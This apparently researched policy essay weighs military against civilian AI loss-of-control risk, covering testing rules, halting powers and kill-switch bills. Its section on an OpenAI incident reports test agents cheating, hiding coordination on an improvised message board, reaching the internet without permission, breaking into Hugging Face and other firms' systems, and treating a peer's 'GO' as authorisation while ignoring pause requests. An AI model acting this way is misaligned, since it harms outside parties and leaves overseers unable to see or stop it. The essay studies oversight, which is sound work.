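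In October 2026 The Intercept revealed that the US Army wanted something similar. Its programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, is meant to produce agents that enter an adversary's network, copy themselves onto other devices there, disable their targets and erase themselves. Help Net Security reported that, according to the project's web page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". Documents for contractors describe the programme as mainly offensive, and the agents would report back as little as possible.

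These requirements make the agents harder to detect, but also harder to control. An agent that hardly communicates can't easily receive an order to stop, and its operators may not find out that it has gone wrong. Self-erasure would limit how long an agent could do harm, if it worked on every copy, but it would also destroy the evidence engineers need to understand a failure. The Army plans to set triggers in advance for what the agents attack and where, but that doesn't settle what they do on the way to a target. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked whether an agent might pass through an American water utility to reach its target and "take that down too".

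ECHOTRIBBLE may never produce a working tool. Tom's Hardware reports that the programme is still at an early prototype stage, and that in October the Army was narrowing 65 proposals to five. Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working tool exists, and Army Cyber Command did not answer questions about how it would prevent accidental damage. ECHOTRIBBLE is good evidence that the Army wants self-copying agents with little supervision, as Dubber and Lazar predicted states would. We can infer very little from it about whether anyone can build them, or whether the Army would add stricter limits before using them.

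### Smaller wars

Most of this argument is about confrontations between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether smaller wars could be nearly as important, meaning within a factor of ten, and they divide the question into three hypotheses:

- H1: smaller wars make a war between great powers more likely.
- H2: smaller wars increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism.
- H3: smaller wars increase the expected harm from losing control of advanced AI.

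They find reasonable support for the first two and call the third "the most speculative".

War could lead to loss of control of AI by at least three routes. The first is pressure to deploy AI hastily. The second, more unusual route is that a long war can leave a weak state short of officers and civil servants, so it may let AI take over some of their work in intelligence and coordination. If the system turned out to have the wrong goals, it would then have more information and authority than a stable country would have given it. This effect would be much smaller, or could even reverse, if AI helped the remaining officials instead of replacing them. The third is that failures are hard to notice in wartime, though this may matter less than it seems to, since AI monitoring and public sources such as satellite images could make some failures easier to spot.

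Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence. They describe it as thin for one of the routes under H2, in which AI helps terrorist groups work together, and they do not attempt numerical estimates for H3. All three routes to loss of control also require small states or armed groups to obtain AI capable enough to be dangerous. H3 is therefore a reasonable research question, but for now it provides hardly any support for the military account.

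### Which premises survive the replies

The chain of command works well against a slow failure on one's own side, as when officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship and everyone obeyed. But it is poorly suited to a fight between two automated forces, or to an agent that has deliberately stopped communicating.

Written rules also help. Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as The Western Journal reports, the people in charge of an autonomous weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever it uses force. A commander might appropriately let a ship's guns fire at incoming missiles by themselves, so a person need not approve every shot. The directive also calls for realistic testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. These requirements count against the idea that armed forces generally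 rush untested weapons into service, and few civilian companies face anything as strict.

But the directive has large gaps. Its 2023 version exempts cyber capabilities, so it would not cover agents like those the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE. It also would not cover the chatbot in the ship case, which, as Lynch pointed out, wasn't a weapon. The rules are therefore strictest for physical weapons, which Dubber and Lazar consider the least likely to cause a catastrophic loss of control.

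In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement wasn't a treaty, and neither side can easily verify that the other is complying, but both have an obvious interest in sticking to it. The agreement makes a launch by machine less likely, but a president could still decide to launch because of a false report that a chatbot helped to write.

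Armed forces may have many more AI systems that could do serious harm than earlier counts would have shown, which weakens the argument that civilian deployment is more dangerous because it involves far more of them. Military targeting systems and cyber weapons are probably still few by comparison. But before the spring of 2026, anyone counting dangerous military systems would have left out an analyst's chatbot as ordinary office software, and the Pentagon wants millions of people to have one.

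The premise about weapons holds up, though the danger comes less from a runaway machine than from escalation, with people continuing a fight that software started or misreported. The premise about adversaries and speed holds up best, because none of the replies identifies anyone who could stop both sides. It still rests on reasoning and analogy, since no flash war has happened. Secrecy matters most when two systems interact without anyone having been able to test them together. The evidence for haste is stronger than the evidence for any of these premises, at least in the United States, but haste is not unique to armed forces. The claim that AI would give leaders reckless advice in a crisis is the weakest part of the case, because it depends almost entirely on games.

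## How AI is tested before use in finance, logistics and public administration

The civilian account's second premise is that companies and public bodies test AI less than armed forces do. This is hard to judge as a single claim because testing requirements differ between sectors. European law requires a trading firm to test each new trading algorithm, while a freight broker can install route-planning software the day it buys it. For each sector, it helps to know who must test, what they must show, which decision must wait for the result, and whether an outsider checks.

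### Banks and trading firms

Banks have had testing guidance for longer than most industries. In 2011, American regulators issued guidance on the statistical models that banks use to approve loans and estimate losses. They replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which two other banking agencies also adopted. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks test their own models, normally before first using them. Their validators check whether a model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with what later happened, and watch for any decline once it is in use. Validators should know enough to challenge the developers and have enough authority to require changes.

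A bank can avoid much of this. If the business need is urgent, it can use a model before validating it, as long as it considers extra controls such as limits on the model's use. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. They also left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", so each bank decides how to control those. Banks therefore have hardly any advice on validating an agent that can move money, although they have detailed advice on validating the kinds of credit model they have used for decades.

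Trading rules are stricter. Since 2018 EU law has required firms to test a trading algorithm outside the live market before they deploy it or change it substantially. The firm has to show that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, doesn't add to disorder in the market and keeps working under stress. Someone chosen by senior management must then approve its use. The firm again tests its own software, but it must also check that the software works properly with the exchange's systems, and its regulator can demand the records. These rules apply to algorithmic trading whether or not the program uses AI.

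In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in late 2024, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, mostly because it came from outside suppliers. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that if many firms relied on similar models, they could all misjudge the same risk. A firm that tests only its own model would not discover this. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the British authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach and urged them to run AI-specific stress tests.

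The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found similar gaps in other countries. It described authorities' monitoring of AI as still at an early stage and short of data (FSB, 2025). According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB listed problems with model governance among the weaknesses that are particularly hard to monitor. Authorities may therefore have validation rules without knowing how carefully banks follow them.

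Banks are adopting agents. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of financial firms reported actively adopting them, though more than half of those were only running pilots. In June 2026 the FSB proposed twelve voluntary practices in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version, published on 15 October, added that firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The final version also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". That comparison would have been a poor guide to testing, because new system access doesn't change an employee's skills. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning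 that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

### Power grids

American grid operators must follow reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation and approved by the federal energy regulator. Operators who break them can face fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation. Before an operator changes the software on its most important control systems, it normally has to test the change and confirm that its security controls still work. Auditors can check the records. But because the test is about security, an AI scheduler that hackers can't reach could pass it even if it makes terrible decisions in a heat wave.

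Cybersecurity agencies from seven countries have tried to fill part of this gap with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the flow of water through a treatment plant. The agencies advise operators to try an AI system first on test equipment, then on realistic systems that are not in service, and only then on live ones. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, and to ensure that any process that uses AI can return to ordinary automation or manual control. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

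All of this is voluntary, and the agencies admit that current international standards for AI are mostly designed for office computing. Suppliers now build AI into some devices, so an operator may not know what there is to test. The agencies therefore suggest that operators require suppliers by contract to explain these AI features and let operators control when to disable them.

The lack of a binding test for AI decisions does less harm for now than it could, because grid AI mostly makes forecasts and people still make the large decisions. It will matter more if operators give AI more permissions before such a test exists.

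### Freight

Neither the United States nor the EU has a general duty to test logistics software before use. Most safety rules in logistics apply to vehicles and machines. Aircraft autopilots need certification and warehouse robots must meet machinery safety standards, but no outside body has to certify the program that decides which containers go on which ship. The company that buys the program may test it thoroughly, since late deliveries cost money. European cybersecurity law does require larger transport companies to protect their networks, but this leaves the same gap as in the power sector.

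The EU's AI Act would close little of this gap. Its strictest duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, which includes safety components in road traffic management and AI that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. The list doesn't cover freight planning as such, so a warehouse might need well-tested software to assign jobs to its staff but not to decide when a hospital's supplies leave. Lawmakers drew up the list mainly to protect people's safety and rights. A single late container rarely threatens these, but a fault that stopped deliveries across a country would. Of the sectors here, logistics supports the premise most clearly.

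### Government offices

In April 2025 the White House budget office set requirements for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects its expected real-world use, assess its likely effects, and have the results reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. An agency must stop using any system that doesn't comply. But the agency that wants the system also tests it, reviews it and decides whether it is good enough. Its chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular system, and none of the requirements apply to national security systems.

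The EU's rules are more demanding but do not yet apply. Companies that sell AI for high-risk uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, will have to test it before sale against measures they have set in advance, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

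Even then, most of these companies will assess their own compliance. Systems already on the market will largely be exempt from the duties until someone changes their design significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by a final deadline. Systems released during the postponement can therefore stay in use for years without meeting the duties.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, so it is evidence about AI only by analogy. It shows what can go wrong when a government automates decisions about hundreds of thousands of people without first checking that the decisions are accurate and legal.

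Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income for longer periods, often a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared those records with the income people had reported while on benefits. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips or other details, the department divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

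For example, someone might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spread the earnings across the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. The arithmetic was correct, but the department then demanded repayment of money the person did not owe.

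Before Robodebt, officials looked into such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt, sometimes by finding payslips several years old. This reduced officials' work so much that the department could send about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously sent in a year.

The government had several warnings that averaging was unlawful. Lawyers at another department, Social Services, raised the problem in late 2014, but the proposal that ministers considered in 2015 stated that no new law was needed. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal found that debts based on averaging had no legal basis. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, and the government neither challenged them in court nor changed its method. An outside law firm reached a similar view in 2018, and officials left its advice in draft. The government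 didn't stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, when it was about to concede a case in the Federal Court.

In 2021 a judge of that court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

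An ordinary software test would not have caught the problem, because the program did exactly what its designers intended. Officials could have caught it by comparing a few hundred calculated debts with real payslips, or by waiting for a clear legal opinion. Lawyers gave the right answer before the launch, but nobody with the power to block the scheme insisted on hearing it. A testing requirement does little to prevent such failures unless a bad result can stop the launch.

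Robodebt was not a loss of control in the International AI Safety Report's sense, because ministers could have ended it at any time. It ran for more than four years because the people who could stop it did not accept that anything was wrong. Newer rules might also miss a similar scheme. EU lawmakers meant the AI Act to exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people, and the American bank guidance excludes simple arithmetic and most rule-based software.

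### Why a tested model can still fail

Robodebt's flaw was there from the first day. Other systems pass a proper test and become dangerous later, because something around the model changes.

American bank regulators warn that suppliers may not share their code or data, so a bank may have to judge a model mostly by its outputs. If the supplier updates the model, the bank's last validation describes a version it no longer uses. The EU's trading rules require a new test after a "substantial" change, but someone has to decide what counts as substantial, and small changes can cause large losses. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in a failure that did not involve AI. A technician had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers, and an old function on the eighth began to send out orders. Testing the new code more thoroughly would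 not have prevented the loss, because the fault was on the server that didn't have it.

A company may also give a model new permissions, so that a program tested as an adviser starts taking actions. Conditions may differ from anything in the training data, as in a record heat wave. Or the model may interact with other automated systems that its testers never knew about. The bank regulators advise banks to consider how their models depend on each other and whether they share data or assumptions. But a bank can examine only its own models, so it can't test how they will react to a competitor's.

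### Finding a fault in a battery scheduler

Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find faults in how components interact. It treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They stress that a larger system might become dangerous even if every AI system in it works exactly as its developers trained it to. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The power grid example that follows is invented.

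Suppose a grid operator lets an AI scheduler decide when a region's large batteries charge and discharge. The company that owns the batteries uses a trading agent to sell some of the stored energy.

The analysts start with the loss they want to prevent, a blackout, and the dangerous state that could lead to it, which is having less than 300 megawatt-hours (MWh) stored in the grid's batteries. The region's largest power station supplies 400 megawatts (MW), and if it fails, the batteries must replace its output for the 45 minutes that backup plants need to start.

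Next the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. The human dispatcher sets limits for the scheduler, and the scheduler sends commands to the batteries. The batteries report their charge through their supplier's cloud service. When the analysts add the trading agent, they notice that two programs can drain the same batteries, and that the scheduler receives data on the effect only through the supplier.

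They then go through each command and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for too long. The "discharge" command is dangerous if the batteries are already close to 300 MWh, or if it continues after they reach that level.

Finally, they ask why the scheduler might give that command anyway. For example, the supplier may have updated its cloud service to refresh the readings every half hour instead of every minute. On a hot evening, the scheduler reads 700 MWh and discharges 400, which should leave exactly 300. But the trading agent sold 200 MWh ten minutes earlier, and the reading doesn't show it yet, so only 100 MWh are left. If the power station now fails, the batteries will run out after 15 minutes, half an hour before the backup plants are ready.

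The scheduler kept the reserve it was set to keep, the trading agent sold only what its owner allowed, and the cloud service correctly reported the last reading it had taken. Each would pass its own test. The analysts can now add requirements for the system as a whole. The scheduler must not discharge batteries based on old readings, the trading agent must not sell the reserve, and the supplier must announce changes in advance. The operator can test all three before the next heat wave.

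STPA doesn't show how likely the fault is, and its results depend on how accurate and complete the diagram is. If the battery company adds its trading agent a year after the analysis, the fault appears, but nobody looks for it unless they repeat the analysis. Barrett and colleagues also limit their study to a simple control system, leaving systems with several AI agents or no single controller to future research. The civilian economy has no single controller, so STPA is better suited to a single grid or port than to interactions between many companies' systems.

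### The Pentagon's test office

Major American weapons go through a stage of testing that few civilian systems face. The armed services test them with ordinary troops under realistic conditions. Unlike a bank's validators, who work for the bank, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation doesn't work for the service that wants the weapon. It approves the test plans and reports to Congress, and a major weapon normally can't go into full production before that report. Directive 3000.09 adds further reviews for autonomous weapons.

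In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons testing office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law didn't require. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, gives the number of authorised civilian positions as 89 before the order, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting point of 126 positions, of which 106 were filled.

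The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished their tests and others had ended or merged, so the cuts don't explain the whole drop. But the remaining staff told GAO that they each had to oversee more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well. They also worried that the services could avoid some tests by using a faster route for buying weapons.

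Hegseth argued that the Pentagon's testing-oversight office did redundant work and slowed weapons delivery. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the services still run their own tests. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that GAO found only a risk, and no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. This is somewhat reassuring, but a smaller office is also less likely to find such a case.

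The office's contribution is also limited because it oversees weapons and other major military programmes, not office software such as the chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship.

### Where civilian AI is less tested

The premise that military AI is tested more strictly than civilian AI holds for a major weapon compared with a freight planner or a bank's new agent. The weapon requires a realistic test and a report from an independent office, and neither of the others has a comparable requirement. For benefits software, whether the premise holds depends on the country and the date. American agencies must already test high-impact systems, though they judge the results themselves. The EU's equivalent duties do not take effect for more than a year.

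EU law requires firms to test trading algorithms before use, whereas the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover military cyber agents. Rules are only a rough guide to how much testing people do. A freight company may test its software for months without any legal duty to do so, and a weapons programme may satisfy every rule on paper while an overworked official skims the test results.

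How well AI is tested may depend more on how new it is than on who uses it. Banks have long validated credit models, and the Pentagon has tested missiles for decades, but both have much weaker rules for chatbots and agents, which can take on new tasks without anyone installing a new system. If the armed forces and the civilian economy both adopt agents faster than they learn to test them, the argument that control is more likely to be lost in civilian systems can no longer rest on a large difference in testing. It then depends more on the claims that nobody can halt civilian systems and that they could fail together.

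## Who can order civilian AI systems to stop

Plenty of people can stop a single civilian AI system. A bank can switch off its own agent, and an AI company can close a customer's account. The civilian account makes a narrower claim, that nobody could stop a large number of these systems before a failure did serious harm. Anyone who could do so would have to pass four tests:

1. They can see the failure.
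2. They have the legal power to stop the systems.
3. They have the technical means to do it.
4. They can act within the intervention window, before it is too late to prevent the harm.

A halting authority needs all four, because a switch is no use to someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong. The test of time comes down to a sum:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < intervention window

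Suppose a fault takes six hours to do irreversible damage, and engineers can switch the system off in a minute. They will still be too late if the fault starts at midnight and nobody notices it until the engineers arrive at work.

### Operators and sector authorities

The operator, meaning the organisation that runs a particular system, nearly always has the legal power to stop it and usually has the means, but may not understand what is going wrong. When Knight Capital's servers began sending orders by mistake in 2012, its engineers didn't know which program was responsible. They made the losses worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Knight's failure did not involve AI, but the operator of an AI agent could easily face the same confusion, since it is often harder to tell why an agent did something than why an ordinary program did.

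An operator also can't stop anyone else's system. In the invented battery example, the grid operator could switch off its own scheduler but not the trading agent, which belonged to another company.

Some sectors have an authority that can stop many operators at once. On the American grid, a reliability coordinator monitors a large region and can order power companies to disconnect plants, lines or customers. The companies must obey unless the order would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. The coordinator monitors voltages and power flows rather than software, so it may never learn that an AI system caused the problem, but disconnecting a power plant stops the harm whichever program was running it. Stock exchanges can halt trading, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order a ground stop, which keeps planes from taking off, as it did in November 2026.

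Even a strong authority can act too late. The FAA had the legal power and the means to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, whose faulty flight software was not AI, after the first crash in October 2018. It did so only in March 2019, three days after the second crash, because it hadn't accepted earlier that the aircraft was too dangerous to fly.

No authority both monitors a whole country's freight-planning or ordinary office software and has the power to suspend it. A transport inspector can take an unsafe lorry off the road but can't suspend the route-planning software used across the country.

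### The model provider's switch

Many of the newer civilian AI systems send their requests to models that a few companies run on their own servers. A bank's agent in Frankfurt and a shipping company's agent in Singapore may both stop working if one American company switches off one model. The claim that nobody can halt civilian AI assumes thousands of separate systems across the economy, each with its own owner, but these few companies may be able to stop many of them at once.

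Anthropic used this switch in June 2026 on the US government's orders. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic cut off every customer the same day, although it said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The government was worried that people could get round the model's safeguards and misuse it, rather than about loss of control, but the case shows that one company can withdraw a widely used model worldwide within hours. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 about two and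 a half weeks later.

This is a serious problem for the view that control is most likely to be lost in civilian systems, but the switch only stops AI that runs on the provider's models. Banks' credit models, trading algorithms and most route planners run on other software, often on the firm's own computers, and some of them already act without anyone's approval. The switch therefore covers the fastest-growing part of civilian AI, but much less of the AI that acts on its own today.

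Cutting off a model also doesn't necessarily stop the application that uses it. After the June directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find every tool that called the two models and check what those tools did when a model was unavailable. Some businesses set their software to switch to another model automatically. Switching solves the problem if the fault lay in the first model, but if an agent is making bad payments because someone gave it the wrong permissions or data, the replacement model may keep making them.

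Finally, a provider mostly sees requests, not their consequences. If a wholesaler's agent asks a model to rearrange 400 deliveries, the request looks routine, and the provider cannot know that a hospital will run out of blood bags on Thursday as a result. Providers are more likely to notice something that looks suspicious in itself, such as an attempt to break into a computer network. The provider was slow even in the main case of 2026, which was of this more noticeable kind.

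### Eight days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks were so hard that none of its models had ever solved them, and the agents rarely gave up. The agents started looking for ways to cheat, shared what they found on a message board they improvised, reached the internet without permission and broke into other companies' systems. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

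| Date | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet during training | One team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed, then restored their message board | OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 9–10 July | Broke into an application hosted by Modal, a cloud company, and found login details for Hugging Face | OpenAI did not realise what was happening |
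| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face and reached many of its servers | Hugging Face fought the attack |
| 13–19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the break-in on the 16th without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | Lost access as OpenAI began to stop the tests | OpenAI received an alert on the 19th, made the connection on the 20th and announced it on the 21st |

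Fortune (2026) dated the start of the attack to 9 July, when the agents were breaking into other companies' systems but had not yet got into Hugging Face's.

OpenAI was in an unusually good position to stop its agents because it had built the models, ran them on its own computers, and needed nobody's permission to switch them off. It began stopping the tests on the day of the alert, but the alert came eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face and six days after that attack had ended. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected by the break-in, apparently unaware that its own agents were responsible.

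Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own servers but could not switch them off, and they went on to attack OpenAI's network instead. OpenAI could switch the agents off, but for about a week it could not see the attack.

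Part of the trouble was that information did not reach the right people at OpenAI. One team had seen an agent use the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know how significant this was. They cleared the board only as a side effect of rebuilding the service, and the agents had a new board by 8 July.

The agents also gave each other orders. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission to attack them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents refused to take part, and some ignored requests from their peers to pause. People can't rely on an agent that accepts instructions from any other agent to obey a stop order, so they need a way to cut off its computing power or network access from outside.

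OpenAI's slowness with its own agents doesn't necessarily mean it would be even slower with a customer's, because it watches its products more closely than it watched these tests. It had not switched on the monitoring software that it used for much of its other internal work. In later experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved that monitoring using what it had learned from this incident, so the monitoring may work less well in the next one, which could look different.

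There is little independent evidence on the delay. OpenAI commissioned two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. That period leaves out the warning in May and the six days before the alert.

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because staff who are in doubt now pause the activity instead of discussing it at length. It speeds up the decision but does not help when a failure sets off no alert.

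Other incidents suggest that noticing a problem usually takes longer than responding to it. When a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, went wrong, people stopped it within an hour of detecting the problem. By contrast, nobody noticed for weeks that AI agents had accessed a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The British figure shows that people can decide and act within an hour of detecting a problem, but not how quickly the institute detects one.

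### Downloaded models and the cost of switching off

A provider can't cut off a model that people have already downloaded. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. If the publisher withdraws the model, new users may find it harder to get, but the existing copies keep working. Only the people running those copies can stop them, or the cloud companies if the copies run on rented computers.

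The Journal reported that Hugging Face ended the attack in July with help from an open-weight model from China. No provider could have switched the model off halfway through, an advantage that criminal or careless operators also have. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so providers will probably be able to switch off a smaller share of dangerous systems than they can now.

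With hosted models, the difficulty is often the harm that switching off would do. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a model is about to cause $10 billion of damage. Leaving it on then costs $1 billion on average. If cutting it off would certainly prevent the damage but cost customers $2 billion in lost business, a sensible official would leave it on. If customers could quickly move to a backup and lose only $200 million, the official should cut it off. In general, the cut-off is worthwhile only if

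chance of failure × damage prevented > harm from the cut-off

The numbers are invented, but they show why a switch may become harder to use as more services depend on it. People will wait for stronger evidence before using it, and by then it may be too late to intervene.

The June cut-off is a poor guide to how bad this would be. Fable 5 was still new, so few businesses can have rebuilt essential work around it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Switching off a model that had handled a country's payments and hospital bookings for five years would do far more harm.

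### What governments can order

The US government had enough legal power to bring about the June cut-off, but lawyers disagree about how secure that power is. The government has not published the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the order most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence to export something. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog was more doubtful. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, and it is unclear whether letting a customer use a model on Anthropic's servers counts as releasing it to them.

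Even if the order was lawful, export control is poorly suited to an emergency such as a model malfunctioning inside an American bank, because it limits only what foreigners can obtain. In June, the order also stopped use by Americans only because Anthropic cut off everyone rather than trying to sort its users by nationality. Anthropic complied but objected to the process, and said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a clear and transparent law.

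Other emergency powers have similar gaps. The US energy secretary can order measures to protect the grid once the president declares a grid security emergency, but the legal definition covers only deliberate attacks and solar storms. A regional blackout caused by a scheduling program's mistake would not clearly qualify.

Neither of the measures announced on 29 September 2026 fills these gaps. The executive order directs federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" and sets a 60-day deadline for a proposed legal definition, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. It gives nobody the power to stop an AI system. The other measure, an accord with AI companies, is voluntary, so officials can't use it to force a company to switch off a model. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order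 and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the industry instead of regulating it. An earlier order, from June, allows the government to assess the security risks of the most advanced models before release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*, but that doesn't amount to a power to stop them.

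As of July, federal law didn't require companies to keep a way of shutting their models off, MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* reported. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to change this, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to limit, suspend or shut down a model if, for example, it sabotaged a shutdown instruction, or if its unintended behaviour killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, and the company would carry it out because the government would have no direct access to its servers. Companies might also have to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version, which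 would make a cut-off less harmful and therefore easier to order.

The bill would cover only commercial systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. It might not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others, but the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. The bill was still in committee on 26 November.

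The European Commission has had a clearer power since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission therefore has the legal power, and it can use the provider's technical means. But it depends on companies to tell it about most failures. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice have two days from learning of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to report it, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until it was over. The Commission would also normally investigate and talk to the provider before restricting a model, which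 works better for a model that has been unsafe for months than for one that is doing damage now. The Act also mostly excludes research and testing before release, a gap it shares with the Kill Switch bill.

### Emergency plans and the jobs nobody has

In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They noted that early warning relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few outside checks. They want governments and companies to agree on a definition of loss of control and on its warning signs, and governments to consider making companies report incidents. They also want developers to write and practise procedures for escalating a problem. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system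 gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, discusses in more detail how people should respond once control is lost. He distinguishes accidents, such as automated systems reacting to each other too fast for people to follow, from adversarial cases, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Against an adversary he recommends increasingly strong measures, which officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they are confident the threat has gone.

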